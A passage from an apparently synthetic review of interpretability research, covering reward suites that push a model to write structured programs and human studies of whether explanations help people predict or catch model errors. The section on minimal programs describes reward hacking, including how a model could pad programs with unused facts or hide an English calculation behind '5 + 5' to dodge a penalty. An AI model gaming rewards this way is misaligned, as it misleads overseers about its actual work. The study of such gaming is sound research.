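min(0.25P, 0.75) + min(0.30C, 0.90)

where P is the number of predicates (named facts or rules) apart from the one that returns the answer, and C is the number of arithmetic constraints. In one of the model's programs, Walter works 5 days a week for 4 hours a day, earns $5 an hour and saves three quarters of his pay for school. The program states these four facts and multiplies them in one constraint, so it would earn 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05 of a possible 1.65. If a program simply assigns a number as the answer, the reward shrinks to a fifth. The third suite also shifts its weights during training, so that a correct answer counts for 15 per cent of the reward at first and 45 per cent at the end.

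The table compares the first and third suites under all four prompts. When allowed up to 20 tries, the software stops at the first program that returns a number, even if that number is wrong. A program has valid structure if it contains at least one extra predicate and one constraint.

| Prompt | Reward suite | Accuracy, one try (%) | Accuracy, up to 20 tries (%) | Valid structure, up to 20 tries (%) |
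|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal template | 1 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 0.3 |
| Minimal template | 3 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 0.0 |
| Numbered steps | 1 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 1.6 |
| Numbered steps | 3 | 64.3 | 83.7 | 89.6 |
| Numbered steps and a review | 1 | 74.4 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
| Numbered steps and a review | 3 | 72.0 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
| Every number as a named fact | 1 | 34.4 | 66.9 | 94.7 |
| Every number as a named fact | 3 | 26.3 | 62.4 | 90.4 |

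Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, in which structured programs score only 62 to 74 per cent. Those scores all come from the last prompt, which produced structured programs and low accuracy under every suite. With the two numbered-step prompts, the third suite raised valid structure from under 2 per cent to about 90 per cent. With several tries, accuracy fell by 6.1 points under one prompt and 0.8 points (three problems out of 375) under the other. With a single try, it fell by 21 points under the plain numbered-step prompt. Retrying makes up for many programs that do not run. Each combination has only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

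They also interpret the minimal programs as reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. This interpretation fits the two numbered-step prompts, which ask for intermediate computations in code. It fits the minimal template less well, because that prompt's example sets the answer equal to the "final numeric answer", so a model that writes the finished number there is following its instructions.

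Valid structure is a limited measure of auditability because it counts parts without checking that they matter. An unused fact about the colour of Walter's car would raise P as much as a fact about his hourly wage. A model could also work out 10 in English, then write 5 + 5 in the constraint, which might avoid the penalty for assigning a number directly.

### Names that keep their ordinary meaning

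The reward for resembling a reference program comes closer to training on meaning. It averages two scores, the similarity between numerical representations of the two programs and the share of the reference program's predicate names that the model also uses. Mellgren and colleagues include it because programs are easier to follow when their names fit the problem. With numbered steps and several tries, the share of programs counted as similar rose from 8 per cent under the first suite to 32 per cent under the second and 40 per cent under the third.

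A program can use the right names but give them the wrong values. Suppose the model swapped two facts about Walter, recording 5 hours a day and $4 an hour. His savings would still come to $75, because 4 × 5 and 5 × 4 are equal. The program would keep its full rewards for correctness and structure, and its score for shared names would not change, since that score depends only on which names occur. As with the misread digits in the parity task, the mistake would affect the output only under a different rule. For example, a program that used these facts to calculate Walter's weekly hours would output 25 instead of 20.

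## Studies of people who check the explanations

Mellgren and colleagues reward familiar names because they expect people to follow such programs more easily. Experiments with people can test expectations of this kind by measuring whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's output or whether it helps them notice that the output is wrong. These are different outcomes, because someone who can reproduce a model's calculation exactly may still not see that the result is absurd.

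### Few features and visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. One version used two features, bathroom count and floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment.

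In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed best and those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them. On typical apartments, people followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although following either would have improved their estimates.

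To test whether people could detect the model's errors, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom however many bedrooms there are, so it priced this apartment far too high. The table shows how seeing the model's weights affected people's corrections.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Correction when weights were visible |
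|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | smaller |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before learning about the model | no detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | no guessing of the model's output; some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | smaller without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

Using fewer features had no strong effect on how people corrected the model, so the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. Fewer features helped people predict the model's output but not catch its mistakes. The weights were the whole model, so an unfaithful explanation cannot be the reason people missed those mistakes.

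Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who can work out the model's predicted price may become anchored to it. But in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to work out the price, people still corrected the model less when they could see its weights. The effect of the warning better fits their other suggestion, that the extra numbers distract people from the apartment itself.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) studied a related ability, telling which model is more accurate, and found no evidence that the number of features matters.

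### Sparse layers and short explanations

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the last layer of a neural image classifier with a sparse one that uses 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent.

Participants saw pictures representing five features that the layer used for a class, and each feature's weight, but not the class name. They chose which of three photographs the network would score as the best match. Over about 1,000 tasks, they chose correctly 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the dense one. Random guessing would give 33.3 per cent.

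Much of the improvement may reflect how much of the decision people could see. Five features are a sixth to a quarter of those the sparse layer uses for a class, but only 0.2 per cent of those available to the dense layer. Making more of the decision visible is an advantage of sparsity, but it does not show that any single feature became easier to understand. The improvement did not come from purer features, because both layers used the same underlying ones.

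In another experiment, Wong and colleagues chose misclassified photographs where switching off one feature would have corrected the prediction. Participants thought this feature matched the photograph 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for a randomly chosen feature. The result suggests that people can understand why a known mistake happened. The experiment did not test whether they would have noticed the mistake, because the researchers had already selected the misclassified photographs.

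The best evidence that a sparse layer can help catch errors comes from the researchers' own use of one. They examined a language model that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of an abusive comment. Using the sparse layer, they found that the model now treated such words as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to abusive sentences changed the sparse-layer model's classification 74.4 per cent of the time. The model with its original layer also classified 62.2 per cent of the altered sentences as harmless, so the flaw did not come only from the sparse layer.

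*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined how many concepts people can handle. Its 125 participants looked at photographs of scenes. Three groups marked which concepts on a list, such as "bed" or "sofa", were present. Software converted their answers into scores for four classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as the predicted output. A fourth group saw example photographs instead of concepts.

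| Explanation | Median time per image (seconds) | Concepts present that people recognized (%) | Model output predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example photographs | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

With longer lists, people spent more time on each image but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with 8. They recognized a smaller share of the concepts, but predictions hardly changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts. This limit rests largely on participants' preferences, as 82 per cent preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 per cent chose 64. Prediction results did not drop suddenly at 32, and the researchers did not test recognition with more than 32 concepts.

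*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) reports a study in which people read selections of words from film reviews. In most cases, the shortest selections were not the easiest to understand. A sparsity penalty that keeps removing words can therefore remove context that a reader needs.

People also accept gaps in an explanation. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), participants rated how easy models were to understand. They gave a higher rating to a model with six explained contributions and an unexplained remainder of 10 per cent than to a fully visible linear model with 14 features. The rating fell when the remainder grew to 40 per cent. Someone who wants a short trace may therefore accept a small bypass, even when it could determine a close decision.

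### Concepts that people can check

Concept bottleneck models give people concepts to compare with the input. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models with 705 people and only six concepts per task. In their first study, 363 participants classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The model, whose concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", misclassified two of the emails.

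Participants without help were right 76 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the model's label were right 81 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the concepts were right 83 per cent of the time, whether or not they could change the concepts. The differences among the three groups with help were not statistically significant. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they could not change were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label.

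This is direct evidence that named concepts can help people catch errors, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Judging from the overall figures, both groups were right about 87 per cent of the time on emails the model classified correctly, so the concepts seem to have helped specifically with its mistakes. Readers can check "time pressure" against the email, whereas a weight of $350,000 per bathroom does not help them notice anything unusual about an apartment.

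The second study used photographs of two sparrow species. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models improve on a bare label only when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively change them. The evidence for the last condition is weaker, because participants chose whether to change concepts, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The concept detector passed only yes-or-no concepts to the final classifier, and the researchers trained the two separately. This limits leakage, so people may benefit less from concept models that leak more.

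The number of changes people make is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts split their changes almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features. Lay participants with accurate models mostly made adjustments, apparently to learn how the model worked.

### Errors in written reasoning

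A written chain of thought has no fixed list of concepts, so a reader has to judge whole sentences. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting such reasoning. They recruited 50 people in university classes. A language model wrote the traces, and the researchers inserted one error into some of them.

| Format | Preferred overall (%) | False alarms on correct traces (%) | Inserted error located (%) |
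|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 12.5 | 60.0 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 |
| Most common answer from several chains | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 |
| Plan, then solution | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 |
| Template from earlier problems | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did poorly on both measures of checking, and plain steps did best. The results only partly support the conclusion that preference and performance diverge. Participants most often said errors were easiest to locate in ordered subproblems, and they did locate 90.5 per cent of the errors in that format, though they also raised the most false alarms there.

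The differences in false alarms may be due to only a few people. For example, rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent would fit 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24. Each participant also saw all six formats of the same problem, some with an error and some without, so they could have found errors by comparing versions.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people only one trace, which explained a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Participants reported an error in 69.0 per cent of traces that contained a contradiction, 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, 39.4 per cent of those that omitted an important step and 15.5 per cent of correct traces.

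Participants' trust correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with the verdict. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read a correct trace. A confident tone reduced reports of errors from 47.0 to 40.5 per cent without increasing trust.

The result for omissions is the most relevant to sparse traces, which leave things out by design. If a sparsity penalty removes a factor that the network used, the reader may not notice. However, moral explanations are very different from symbols or circuits. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have considered the omitted steps too obvious to mention.

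### Language models as substitutes for people

Because studies with people are expensive, many researchers use language models as judges. Park and colleagues gave six models the same error-detection task, and omissions were the hardest errors for the models too. The models detected 30 to 68 per cent of omissions, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions. A model judge's results also depend partly on its instructions. A more detailed instruction raised detection of omissions from 31 to 79 per cent without more false alarms. An instruction that targeted omissions raised it to 90 per cent, but also led to false alarms on half of the correct traces.

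A model judge can also predict another model's output without using the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) gives language models concept explanations of a text classifier and measures how well they predict its labels. It recommends this method as a large-scale approximation of studies with people, not a replacement for them. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They chose texts of which the classifier labelled about half correctly, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Judges that received only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score that high, they must have given the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40 per cent of its mistakes.

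Explanations added little to these scores. In one task, the concept for "dentist" was a list of words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" or "Scholarship" and "Professor", depending on the method. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. Differences between methods were clearer on harder tasks, so the judges may not have ignored the explanations altogether.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut, but Poché and colleagues found that it creates another. The best explanation was then one that just named the predicted class. A judge could learn from it that Class 1 meant "surgeon" and then classify new texts without knowing anything about how the classifier worked. A perfectly label-pure symbol in Liu's news classifier would have the same advantage, because it would reveal the hidden class name.

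Other tests ask a judge to find the odd one out. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a version with four texts that activate a feature and one that does not. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied an odd-one-out test to features of a protein model. A language model judge was right in 34.3 per cent of trials, and a simple rule based on which amino acids the feature highlighted was right in 36.3 per cent. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model, 16 also passed with the rule. A feature can therefore pass because of one obvious property, even if it responds to something more complicated.

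A high rate of agreement between a model judge and people can also be misleading when most answers are the same. *C²R* (2026) reports that a model judge matched people 97.3 per cent of the time when predicting whether a feature would activate, with a correlation of 0.74. Suppose a person and a judge both answer "no" 93 times, both answer "yes" 4 times and disagree 3 times. They match 97 per cent of the time, with a correlation of about 0.71, but a judge that always answered "no" would still match the person about 95 per cent of the time. Agreement on this task also does not show that the judge would find and miss the same mistakes in a reasoning trace as a person would.

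### Easy to follow but unfaithful

People can perfectly predict a network's output from pure symbols that the network does not use to compute the label. Several of these studies were designed in ways that hide this problem. Ramaswamy et al. used only images where the concept explanation and the model gave the same output, so participants never saw an explanation that disagreed with the model. Lim et al. and Park et al. inserted errors into finished text. Finding such an error shows that a person can read critically, but does not show how the model reached its answer.

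*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later sentence in a model's reasoning depends on. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning that two language models wrote for school mathematics problems, then had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the removed one. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four sentences the later one depended on. They were right 29 per cent of the time, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

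In one example about a runner's sprints, the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than on the sentence that restates the problem, as a reader might expect. Without that remark, the model started its next sentence differently.

The test is quite strict, because removing a remark may change what a model writes next without changing its solution. Low scores therefore show that people cannot tell from reading alone which sentences affected the next part of the text, but people may still judge correctly which facts the final answer depends on. To test the same ability with symbols, researchers could ask people to distinguish an intact network's traces from those of a copy whose output no longer depends on its symbols.
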